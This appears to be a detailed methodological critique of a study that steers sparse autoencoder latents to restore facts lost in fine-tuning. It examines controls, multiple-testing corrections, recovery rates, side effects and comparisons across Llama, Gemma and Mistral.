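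*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how to match controls on activity. The researchers trained SAEs on two small Pythia language models and selected latents that fired unusually often before a particular token. They then ablated each latent and checked whether this hurt the prediction of that token more than the prediction of others. Of the 405 selected latents that had a matched control, 45% passed. The controls were about as active and were tested in the same way on the same tokens, but only 0.5% of them passed. The researchers could therefore measure how often an unrelated latent passes instead of assuming a rate.

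A matched control for *MoRFI* would repeat the whole search on other latents. For Llama's 160 increasing latents, an experimenter would draw 160 that the trend tests rejected, each paired with a candidate that fires about as often and as strongly on the questions. They would screen these at 0.4, tune the best 40 at the same 15 coefficients, and run the top ten from each search on the test questions. This would double the compute needed for the search.

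The screening results would also give a rough error rate for the shortlist. Suppose that 30 candidates gain more than 5%, and so do 6 controls from an equally large group of ordinary latents. About a fifth of the candidates' successes could then be expected without the trend tests. Ordinary latents may have real effects, so this error rate measures how much the trend tests help, and the held-out questions are still needed to rule out luck.

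### Random directions

If random latents do as well as the candidates, the shortlist adds nothing. If directions drawn at random from the whole residual stream also do as well, the SAE adds nothing either, and the gain may come from how much the steering disturbs the model.

*Many Are My Names*, which studies how a model's assistant persona appears in its latents, put 50 random directions per layer through the same steering tests as its real latents. Each random direction's strength was drawn from the peak activations of real latents. At the three layers, 69%, 77% and 85% of the random directions had no consistent effect beyond a few groups of prompts, compared with 26%, 26% and 21% of the real latents. However, the real latents had already passed several filters that had not been applied to the random directions, which may explain some of the difference.

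Random directions can also be an unfair control because they barely overlap with the directions the model normally uses. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of latents for suppressing personal information, found that random directions sometimes had more effect than the selected latents. The researchers suspected that random directions might disrupt a model simply by pushing its activations outside their usual range.

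To check, they replaced each selected latent *f* with 20 other latents *g* from the same SAE, keeping the size of the push the same at every token:

$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha\,\lVert z_{t,f}\,d_f\rVert\,\frac{d_g}{\lVert d_g\rVert}$$

This control changes only the direction, replacing it with another that the SAE learned from real activations. In the steering grids, by contrast, random directions did much less damage than the latents under study. Either type of control can be the harder one to beat, so an experimenter should use both, as well as the matched search.

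The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. A latent that is no different from its 20 controls still has a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of beating them all. With 50 controls, the chance is 1 in 51 (2.0%). These figures hold only for a latent chosen in advance. A latent found by searching has to beat the best results from equally large searches over controls.

### Thousands of tests without a correction

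Dimakopoulos and colleagues don't correct their trend tests for the number of latents. They defend this by noting that a latent must pass both tests, make the list in every resample, and then improve accuracy when steered. A latent that passes by chance in one resample would therefore be excluded.

This argument works for luck in the choice of questions but not for luck in the fine-tuning, because every resample uses the same 42 models. If chance differences in training put a latent's seven averages in rising order, they will probably be in that order in nearly every resample.

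A short calculation shows how often that could happen. There are 5,040 ways to order seven numbers, and 76 of them have at most three pairs out of order, which is the most the Mann-Kendall test allows. A latent whose averages came in random order would therefore pass as rising 1.5% of the time, and as falling equally often. This gives the following numbers if every latent in the SAE had random averages:

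| Model | Passing by chance in each direction | Increasing latents on the shortlist | Decreasing latents on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 494 | 160 | 261 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 494 | 713 | 463 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 988 | 642 | 611 |

The chance figures are probably too high, because latents that never fire can't pass and the resampling removes orderings that depend on tiny differences. Even so, the length of the shortlists is not evidence that the trends are real. The steering results are better evidence, because 26 of the 30 largest gains (the top ten in each model) came from steering against the trend, and random trends would not predict which direction of steering helps.

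Requiring steering to improve accuracy doesn't replace a correction for multiple testing either. About half of all latents with no real effect would beat the unsteered model by chance on any given set of questions. The steering search is itself a large set of tests, with up to 12,630 combinations of latent, sign and coefficient in Llama.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false gain in Llama's whole search below 5%, each gain would have to reach about 4.5 standard errors. The next table applies this to the 40 entries in each model's lists, assuming first that steering changes 10% of answers and then that it changes 20%:

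| Model | Possible tests | Gain needed (10% of answers change) | Entries that reach it | Gain needed (20% change) | Entries that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12,630 | 7.7% | 14 | 10.9% | 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35,280 | 7.6% | 26 | 10.7% | 7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 37,590 | 9.2% | 37 | 13.1% | 32 |

Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary here, because many of the tests overlap. Eleven of the twelve leading latents still pass it under the first assumption and ten under the second. The missing correction therefore barely affects the main results, but it leaves most of Llama's lists in doubt, and possibly most of Gemma's.

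### Knockoffs

Bonferroni's correction guards against even one false discovery, so it can miss many real effects. A more lenient approach limits the false discovery rate, the average share of selected latents that are false discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents' activations.

Each knockoff has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but carries no extra information about the behaviour. A statistical model then predicts the behaviour from the originals and the knockoffs together. Latent *j*'s score *W_j* is the weight on the original minus the weight on its knockoff, ignoring signs. If the latent is irrelevant, the original and the knockoff are interchangeable, so *W_j* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how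 many of the large positive ones are false. The method picks the lowest threshold *t* that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \geq t\}} \leq q$$

where *q* is the target false discovery rate. Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. From the 512 most active latents in one layer, the method selected 129 as related to whether a review was positive, with *q* = 0.1. The threshold was 0.158, so at most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower.

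Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry real information about sentiment and the rest are noise. But missing the threshold doesn't show that a latent is noise, because its effect may be too weak to detect in this sample. Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative scores as signs of misleading latents, but under the method's assumptions, irrelevant latents produce some negative scores by chance.

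The guarantee depends on knowing how the activations are distributed. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a bell-shaped distribution, which fits SAE latents poorly because they are zero most of the time. More importantly for a ranking by steering effect, knockoffs test whether a latent helps predict a behaviour, given the other latents. Guo and colleagues point out that this doesn't test what happens when someone intervenes on the latent. Knockoffs could improve a shortlist, but the steering gains would need their own tests.

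### Checking results as they come in

Experimenters often look at results while a test is running and stop once they seem clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so someone who checks repeatedly has more than a 5% chance of at some point seeing an interval that misses the true value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts confidence sequences to interventions on neural networks. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every new question, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value, so the experimenter can stop at any time.

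One way to construct the sequence is to bet against each possible value *m* of the average score. The bettor starts with one unit of money, and after *n* results has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)\big)$$

Here *B_t* is the score on question *t*, between 0 and 1, and *λ_t* is a stake chosen before seeing that score. If *m* is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 5%. The experimenter can therefore rule out any *m* for which the bettor's one unit has grown to 20.

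The width of the sequence depends heavily on how it is constructed. A simpler method than betting uses only the number of questions and the range of possible scores. For the difference between a steered and an unsteered model on all 10,461 development questions, it gives a margin of 6.6 percentage points either way, which is too wide to confirm even latent 21682's gain of 6.0 points. Betting can give a narrower margin because steering leaves most answers unchanged. In one of Asiaee's comparisons of two simplified networks, the difference was 0.033. The margin was 0.067 with the simpler method and 0.016 with betting, so only betting ruled out a difference of zero.

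A confidence sequence covers one latent, so a search still needs a correction for the number of latents it tests. Asiaee suggests dividing the 5% error rate among the candidates, controlling the false discovery rate, or dropping candidates as soon as they are clearly worse than others. Dropping them early would suit *MoRFI*'s first screen, where fewer than the full 10,461 questions would be enough to identify a latent that sharply lowers accuracy.

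In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera combines such bets with control of the false discovery rate. For each latent, the method compares the model's performance with and without ablation and bets against the hypothesis that the latent isn't needed. It then selects the largest group of latents whose winnings are all high enough for a group of that size. With 89 candidates and a 5% false discovery rate, each latent in a group of six needs winnings of at least 297 units, while a latent selected alone would need 1,780.

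Khera tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences where the model must work out which of two people received something. The method selected six of the 89 candidates, and five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. With knockoffs generated from a bell-shaped distribution, it selected none on the same data. The method should also work for steering if the bets use the difference between steered and unsteered answers, and if each combination of latent, sign and coefficient is treated as a separate candidate.

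## What a gain in accuracy says about the model

The largest accuracy gains in *MoRFI* are too big to be luck, but their size doesn't show why accuracy rose. Dimakopoulos and colleagues favour the explanation that the facts survived fine-tuning but the model lost the ability to retrieve them, and that steering partly restored this ability.

They say that steering shows the latents influence recall, but they do not claim that these directions are the mechanism of forgetting. They attribute only part of the forgetting to lost access, and they note that the best pushes overshoot the known-facts model's internal state instead of restoring it. They take no position on whether SAE latents match features the model uses. Elsewhere their wording is bolder, and they suggest that the latents "encode access pathways to stored knowledge". The main evidence for that is a figure they call the recovery rate.

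### The recovery rate

The recovery rate covers only the questions that the unknown-facts model got wrong and the steered model gets right. It is the share of these that the known-facts model also got right:

$$R_K = P(\text{known-facts model right} \mid \text{steered right, unsteered wrong})$$

For the twelve leading latents, the recovery rate runs from 72% to 87%. The caption of the table that reports these figures wrongly describes them as the share of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning that steering restored, which would be a much stronger result. Llama's latent 27191 has a recovery rate of 74%, but its net gain closes only 8% of the gap between the unknown-facts and known-facts models. Even the best latents close just 39% of it.

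The recovery rate also ignores the answers that steering changes from right to wrong. Suppose steering corrects 900 answers, 700 of which the known-facts model had right, and makes 280 others wrong. The recovery rate is 78% whether the known-facts model had all of those 280 right or none of them.

A rate of 78% means little without knowing what to expect by chance, and the paper gives no such comparison. For Llama, the unknown-facts model gets 82.2% of the questions wrong, and the known-facts model gets 33.3% right. If the gains fell at random among the errors, the recovery rate could be at most

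$$\frac{0.333}{0.822} \approx 41\%$$

This ceiling assumes that the two models never answer the same question correctly. If the known-facts model also got right every question that the unknown-facts model did, the expected rate would be 19%. The ceilings for Gemma and Mistral are about 44% and 38%. The rates for all twelve latents are well above these figures, so steering does not correct answers at random.

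### Easy facts

The gains are unlikely to be random, because some questions are easier than others. The known-facts model is more likely to get a fact right if the fact appears often in the original training data or if a model can partly guess it. Any disturbance may also be more likely to bring back such a fact.

For example, suppose an invented unknown-facts model makes 1,000 errors, 200 on easy questions and 800 on hard ones. The known-facts model correctly answers 90% of these easy questions and 5% of the hard ones, or 220 in all. An arbitrary push corrects 10% of the easy errors (20 answers) and 0.5% of the hard ones (4 answers). If the two models' results are related only through question difficulty, the known-facts model got about 18 of these 24 questions right. The recovery rate is therefore 76%, even though the push has no special connection to recall.

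The natural control is the recovery rate of latents that don't help. Dimakopoulos and colleagues steered 240 rejected latents, and even those that lowered accuracy overall almost certainly corrected a few answers. If their recovery rates were also around 78%, the rate would reflect the questions rather than the latents. If the answers were saved, this comparison would require no new steering.

### Hidden facts and erased facts

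Other research makes it plausible that the facts are still in the model. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) trained a model on one task and then on another. Within 150 steps of training on the second task, accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Retraining on half of the first task's data restored performance to nearly 100% when done at that point, and to 96% when done after training on the second task was complete. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that the strongest models encode over 95% of the facts in a benchmark drawn from Wikipedia, and that most errors are failures of recall.

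In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show how one direction could hide many facts at once. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped only with set B. Recall of set A collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined.

Their explanation starts from the fact that questions about different people look alike inside the model. Let *α* be the size of this shared part, and let *δ̄* be the average error signal from the new facts. To a first approximation, the internal vector *h_a* of every old fact then moves at the same rate in the same direction:

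$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

In a simplified version of the model, this shift favours the part of the vocabulary that contains the new answers. For most old facts, the correct answer still ranks first within its part of the vocabulary, but the new answers now score higher. Subtracting the shift from the transformer's internal vectors, which is close to what steering does, eliminated the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update also restored old facts.

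*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* has related evidence that overlap causes the damage. Learning facts about invented entities caused errors about real ones when the invented names were realistic, such as a city called "Bergadena", but caused almost no forgetting when the names were random codes, even with a million new facts.

This work supports the idea of lost access, but it also strengthens the rival explanation. If the facts are intact and only lightly hidden, many different disturbances might uncover some of them. Palit and colleagues also find that undoing the common shift helps less as fine-tuning continues, because damage to individual facts builds up. In *MoRFI*, by contrast, the gain from Llama's latent 21682 grows from 8.0% in the version whose training stopped early to 33.4% after 50 epochs. The latents may therefore be doing something other than reversing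 a common shift, though the two settings differ in many ways and the results don't contradict each other.

### The questions that improve

Most of the recovered answers are about countries and capitals. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of all newly correct answers that belong to each kind of question and that the known-facts model also had right. The column before them is the net gain as a share of the gap between the two fine-tuned models:

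| Model | Latent | Recovery rate | Gap closed | Country of origin | Country of location | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 27191 | 74.3% | 8% | 16.3% | 16.0% | 14.8% |
| Llama | 20649 | 87.3% | 24% | 56.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama | 10007 | 79.7% | 25% | 33.7% | 19.7% | under 7% |
| Llama | 21682 | 77.7% | 39% | 30.6% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemma | 18360 | 76.1% | 10% | under 8% | 22.8% | 21.6% |
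| Gemma | 5152 | 85.1% | 21% | 37.8% | 23.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemma | 5105 | 80.7% | 21% | 16.6% | 25.0% | 18.6% |
| Gemma | 8277 | 72.3% | 13% | 12.4% | 19.9% | 15.1% |
| Mistral | 41844 | 83.0% | 24% | 38.3% | 14.0% | 8.7% |
| Mistral | 61325 | 83.8% | 38% | 38.4% | 19.9% | 6.5% |
| Mistral | 18848 | 82.2% | 30% | 38.4% | 20.5% | under 8% |
| Mistral | 7859 | 77.1% | 39% | 38.6% | 14.3% | 7.0% |

Questions about a work's country of origin ("Which country was [work] created in?") account for 56.5% of the newly correct answers for Llama's latent 20649. The two kinds of country question together make up only 19% of the training questions but account for more than half of the gains for seven of the twelve latents.

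Dimakopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign that related kinds of fact share structure inside the model. However, these are also the easiest questions in the dataset. Before fine-tuning, Llama reliably gave the right answer to 61% of questions on country of origin, 56% on country of location and 69% on capitals, compared with 9% on the other nine kinds.

The 41% ceiling is therefore too low for a fair comparison. Suppose that on country-of-origin questions the known-facts model scored 70% and the unknown-facts model 40%. Gains that fell at random among the errors on those questions would have a recovery rate of at least 50%, and possibly 100%. The table fits this reading, since country questions account for more than half of the gains for each of the five latents with the highest recovery rates, but less than a third for the three with the lowest. Calculating the expected rate separately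 for each kind of question would show how much of the 72–87% remains unexplained.

### The common-answer hypothesis

Country questions also have few possible answers, and some of those are very common. In the sample prompt that Dimakopoulos and colleagues print for country of origin, two of the four solved examples have the answer "United States of America". Steering that made the model name common countries more often could raise accuracy without restoring any particular fact.

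This is a hypothesis, and *MoRFI* reports no test of it. Steering could raise accuracy this way because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. For example, a test might have 1,000 questions on country of origin, 400 of which have the answer "United States". The unsteered model gets 200 of these right, along with 200 of the other 600. Steering then changes half of its wrong answers to "United States", which corrects 100 answers and leaves 200 still wrong. Even if steering also makes 20 correct answers wrong, accuracy rises from 40% to 48%. The known-facts model probably had most of those 100 American works right, so the recovery rate would be high too.

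Fine-tuning could have made such a gain possible. In Llama's training questions, the two types of question about countries and the one about capitals make up 39% of the known facts but only 5% of the unknown ones. If the researchers drew their mixtures in these proportions, the unknown-facts model was trained on few questions whose answer is a country, and steering might mainly restore its tendency to give such answers. Matching the types of question across mixtures would have removed this difference.

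The labels of two Llama latents also fit the hypothesis. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, describes 10007 as relating to geographic locations and regions, and 20649 as firing on locations, cities and countries. But 20649 helps when subtracted, so the hypothesis works only if subtraction weakens competing answers, such as the names of towns.

A push towards a few common names can't explain the newly correct answers that are capitals, because few places share a capital. These answers are the best evidence against explaining the whole gain that way, and they make up 21.6% of the newly correct answers for Gemma's latent 18360. Some could come from a different shortcut, since a capital's name often resembles that of its region.

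### A test of recall

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed tools for separating these cases. They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which earlier researchers had used to study recall. They judged that the model probably relied on shortcuts for 510 of them, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for it to have memorised.

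One method Saynova and colleagues use is to ask about invented people. A model can't recall where such a person was born, so a confident answer must come from the wording of the question or the look of the name. A similar test of steering would use invented films and songs. If steering made the model name the United States more often for these as well, it would be pushing the model towards an answer rather than helping it recall one. Saynova and colleagues also require an answer to appear among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases, which would help remove lucky guesses.

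A second test needs only the saved answers. For one kind of question, let *f*(*a*) be the share of the model's replies that give answer *a*, and *g*(*a*) the share of questions for which *a* is correct. If the model gave the same replies but dealt them out to the questions at random, its accuracy would be

$$A_{random} = \sum_a f(a)\,g(a)$$

Recall of particular facts raises accuracy above this level. The next table continues the invented example, treating every country except the United States as too rare to affect the sum. In the last row, steering corrects 80 answers in proportion to how common they are and changes nothing else:

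| | Accuracy | Replies of "United States" | *A_random* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 40% | 200 | 8% | 32 points |
| Push towards the common answer | 48% | 520 | 21% | 27 points |
| Restored recall | 48% | 232 | 9% | 39 points |

Accuracy rises by the same amount in both cases, but the difference falls when the latent pushes the model and grows when it restores recall. A real latent might do some of each, and the size of the change would show which effect was larger.

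### Variation between contexts

A latent that restored access to many facts would have to promote different answers to different questions, while one that pushed the model towards common countries would promote the same few answers each time. Measuring how a latent's effect varies between contexts could therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* introduced a method for this. The researchers ablate one latent in up to 64 contexts and record Δ, the change in the score of every token in the vocabulary, for each. They then average the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts:

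$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j)$$

A value near 1 means the latent always promotes and suppresses the same tokens. The researchers applied this measure to three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using latents that help determine which country the model assigns to a city. Among latents with enough data, only 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750, respectively, had one consistent direction of effect. Between 14% and 36% had effects confined to a few directions, and most of the rest showed no clear pattern.

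The researchers conclude that an interpretable latent with a real effect may still be poorly suited to steering. But for factual recall, some variation in effect is desirable, because the right answer changes with the question. The results also come from ablating latents in one small model. Steering adds a much larger, constant push on every token, which could well have a more uniform effect. The same analysis could be run on the twelve leading latents in *MoRFI*, with steering in place of ablation. If steering consistently pushed answers towards common country names, that would favour the common-answer hypothesis.

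### Features that seem to track reasoning

Researchers looking for latents that represent reasoning have met a similar problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected latents that fire more on worked solutions than on ordinary text, taking the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each latent into ordinary text. This was enough to activate between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

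Another language model wrote counterexamples to test 248 of the remaining latents. Some counterexamples contained no reasoning but still activated the latent, and others were paraphrases of worked solutions that no longer activated it. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test is strict, since a latent that responds to both a phrase and some aspect of reasoning would fail it.

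The same researchers steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidates, adding twice each latent's highest activation. They measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

| Test | No steering | Latent 1053 added | Latent 0 added | Latent 578 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

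The paper's abstract describes these changes as minimal, which seems inconsistent with a fall in accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score about 25%, so steering with the first two latents probably stopped the model from giving usable answers. The experiment tested only one steering strength and one sign, so it can't rule out that weaker steering would have helped.

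Better scores wouldn't have shown that the latents represent reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues give the example of a latent that detects the word "wait". Adding it could make the model write "wait" more often, reconsider its work and reach more correct answers. The reasoning would then come from abilities the model already had, and the latent would represent only the word. Similarly, a latent that improves answers about countries doesn't necessarily represent knowledge of any country.

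### Side effects

Steering that improves accuracy on one set of questions can also make something else worse. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early attempt to measure this, steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, held up fairly well for all 29 features. Outside that range they fell sharply, and at the extremes the model's text also deteriorated.

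Even within the safe range, steering sometimes had unexpected effects. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. Steering a feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration more than steering a feature for immigration did. Anthropic concluded that the texts that activate a feature can't be used to reliably predict what steering it will do.

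*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar damage in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Steering it to refuse harmful requests lowered its scores on unrelated tests of knowledge and reasoning. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's steering grids showed that steering strength isn't the only cause of such damage.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses measurements of each latent to try to predict, before any steering, how stable the latent's effect will be across contexts and how far it will spread to latents in a later layer. The main experiment covers 300 latents in Gemma 2 2B.

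Dimakopoulos and colleagues report no tests of fluency or other abilities. Their questions can be answered in a few words, so a latent could score well even if steering it made longer text repetitive or incoherent. They steer strongly, which makes such damage more likely.

Steering could also make some factual answers worse. The breakdown by kind of question counts only newly correct answers, so steering a latent could improve answers about countries while spoiling answers about birthplaces or record labels. Reporting the net change for each kind would show this without further steering. Checking for wider damage would require running each of the twelve steered models, and the unsteered models for comparison, on a general test such as MMLU and on some ordinary prose.

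## Checking the result in other models

Subtracting latent 21682 improves recall in Llama, but subtracting latent 21682 in Gemma would not test the same effect. SAE training starts from random weights, so the numbering is arbitrary and the two latents are unrelated. Decoder directions don't carry over either, because each model has its own residual stream.

An experimenter can repeat the procedure in another model, then compare the pattern of effects and the kind of content affected. *MoRFI* used the same 10,461 development questions for all three models, which also allows a more direct comparison. Dimakopoulos and colleagues could use just the saved answers to count the questions that steering corrects in both Llama and Gemma, and compare that count with the number expected from question difficulty alone.

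### Three models and three set-ups

Dimakopoulos and colleagues kept the procedure the same for each model, but several other things varied:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE release | llama_scope_lxr_8x | gemma-scope-9b-pt-res-canonical | mistral-7b-res-wg |
| Position in the model | After layer 16 of 32 | After layer 21 of 42 | After layer 16 of 32 |
| Latents in the SAE | 32,768 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
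| Activation function | JumpReLU | JumpReLU | ReLU |
| Learning rate in fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 0.0000045 | 0.0000055 |
| Attention dropout | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Unsteered accuracy | 17.8% | 19.1% | 15.7% |

The releases number their layers differently, but all three SAEs read the residual stream exactly halfway through the model. The activation functions for Llama and Mistral come from Bolik and colleagues, who used the same SAE families. Gemma's comes from Neuronpedia's *7-GEMMASCOPE-RES-131K*, a catalogue page for another SAE in the same release. Dropout randomly disables some connections during training. The researchers chose each learning rate so that all seven mixtures converged within 50 epochs.

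Mistral has the largest gains in *MoRFI*, but its SAE also has twice as many latents as the others and is the only one that uses ReLU. Llama's learning rate was about four times as high as the other two models'. Each model has only one SAE and one training recipe, so the results don't show how much of any difference between models comes from the models themselves.

### SAEs from other versions of the model

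The Mistral SAE may not have been trained on the same version of the model that the researchers steered. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024), which introduced the SAE, cites the 2023 Mistral 7B paper but gives no version number. The folder names in JoshEngels's repository *Mistral-7B-Residual-Stream-SAEs* contain only "mistral_7b" and a layer number. Mistral AI released v0.3 in May 2024, the month the paper appeared, so the SAE almost certainly comes from an earlier version, most likely v0.1.

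The measured gains are valid despite this mismatch, because Dimakopoulos and colleagues added the directions to v0.3 and counted v0.3's correct answers. The mismatch matters more for the shortlist, which depends on activations that the SAE may compute less accurately for v0.3, and for any claim that these latents are v0.3's own features. Running the SAE on both versions and comparing the reconstruction errors would show how large the mismatch is.

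All three SAEs were also trained on base models, but the experiment applies them to fine-tuned ones. OX-PIXL's *MMDiff*, a collection of SAE checkpoints, matches the Llama release to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the "pt" in Gemma's release name stands for "pretrained".

*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of transfer by replacing a chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measuring how well the model still predicted text. In Mistral 7B, an SAE trained on the base model did nearly as well as one trained on the chat model, although it needed more active latents per token. The result was similar in Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Transfer failed in Gemma v1 2B, where the weights of the base and chat versions differ more than usual.

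*MoRFI*'s fine-tuning may have changed the models more than ordinary chat training does, since it ran for up to 50 epochs on one narrow task. This training shifted the models' average activation by about a fifth of the length of a typical activation vector. Dimakopoulos and colleagues don't report how well the SAEs reconstruct the fine-tuned models' activations. If reconstruction gets steadily worse as the share of unknown facts grows, some latents could rise or fall for that reason alone. Measuring the reconstruction error for each of the seven mixtures would test this.

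The transfer also failed for a few tokens with very long vectors, which Kissane and colleagues left out of most of their tests. These tokens made up about 0.2% of tokens in base Mistral 7B. Most were the marker that begins every text, but 26% were the first newline in a text. *MoRFI* excludes the opening marker but not newlines when it averages activations over a prompt, and its prompts put the question on a separate line from the instruction. In a prompt of perhaps 20 tokens, one badly reconstructed newline could dominate a latent's average. Repeating the trend tests without such tokens would be an easy way to check this.

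### Comparing gains

These are the best latents in each model:

| Model | Latent | Steered accuracy | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21682 | 23.8% | 6.0 | 33.4% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5105 | 22.7% | 3.6 | 19.0% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 7859 | 21.9% | 6.2 | 39.8% | 39% |

Mistral's relative gain is larger than Llama's mostly because Mistral started from a lower score. If Llama had also started at 15.7%, the same number of extra correct answers would have been a relative gain of 38.0%.

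Latents can rank differently by relative gain than by percentage points. Adding Mistral's latent 21258 gives a larger relative gain than adding Llama's latent 10007 (22.4% compared with 21.7%), but a smaller gain in percentage points (3.5 compared with 3.9).

The share of the gap closed adjusts for how much each model had to recover, but its target, the known-facts model, is an imperfect baseline. By any of these measures, Gemma's best latent has a much smaller effect than Llama's or Mistral's. The models rank in the same order on the test questions. If unsteered accuracy on those questions is close to that in development, the four leading latents produce average gains of about 3.9 points in Llama, 2.0 in Gemma and 4.9 in Mistral.

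The models also had unequal chances to produce a large gain. The search covered 421 shortlisted latents in Llama, 1,176 in Gemma and 1,253 in Mistral, and a longer list is more likely to contain an unusually good latent. The published rankings allow a rough correction. Suppose an experimenter keeps each latent on a list with probability *p*, and *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on are the gains from largest to smallest. The best latent kept is the *j*th on the list if the experimenter keeps that one and drops all those above it, so the expected best gain is

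$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] \approx \sum_j g_j\,p\,(1-p)^{j-1}$$

For increasing latents that the experimenter subtracts, cutting every list to Llama's 160 gives:

| Model | Latents on the list | Best relative gain | Expected best from 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 160 | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 713 | 18.5% | about 12% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 642 | 39.2% | about 31% |

Llama and Gemma look similar before the correction but quite different after it. Mistral still leads, so its longer list doesn't fully explain its lead. The calculation leaves out latents that missed the top 40 on a long list but would have made it on a shorter one, so the true figures could be slightly higher.

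### Comparing coefficients

A coefficient of 0.5 produces pushes of very different lengths in the three models. It matches much better when the unit is the distance that fine-tuning moved the average activation:

| Model | Length of push at 0.5 | Distance moved by fine-tuning | Push relative to that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6 | 2.03 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 113.5 | 45.29 | 2.5 |
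| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.0 | 1.49 | 2.7 |

Comparing raw lengths across models would be misleading, because a push of length 4 is half as long as a typical vector in Mistral but less than 2% as long as one in Gemma.

But the same coefficient can still have unequal effects in different models. At a coefficient of 0.4, steering with latents that had large differences in means but failed the trend tests lowered accuracy by an average of 8.7% in Llama, 4.4% in Mistral and about 2% in Gemma. Llama also works best with weaker steering. Across the 40 entries in each model's ranked lists, the average best coefficient is 0.37 in Llama, 0.55 in Gemma and 0.56 in Mistral.

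Screening every model at 0.4 therefore tests Llama's latents above their typical best strength and the other two models' latents below theirs. This may be one reason so many of Llama's ranked latents have tiny gains. An experimenter could instead screen each model at the coefficient where steering ordinary latents lowers accuracy by the same amount on average, for example 5%.

### Which findings hold in all three models

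| Finding in *MoRFI* | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four leading latents raise test accuracy after 50 epochs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subtracting the whole shift from fine-tuning raises accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steering against the trend has the larger average gain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each leading latent helps with "Which country is [place] located in?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
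| The best subtraction clearly beats the best addition | Yes | No | Yes |
| Decreasing latents clearly gain more than increasing ones | Yes | No | No |
| One latent is far ahead of all the others | Yes | No | No |

Dimakopoulos and colleagues describe decreasing latents as disproportionately useful. The single best latent is a decreasing one in every model, but in Gemma and Mistral it leads the best increasing latent by only about ten questions. In Llama, the ten best decreasing latents gain 10.1% on average, and the ten best increasing ones gain 4.4%. The averages are almost equal in Gemma (8.9% and 8.7%) and in Mistral (21.0% and 20.4%).

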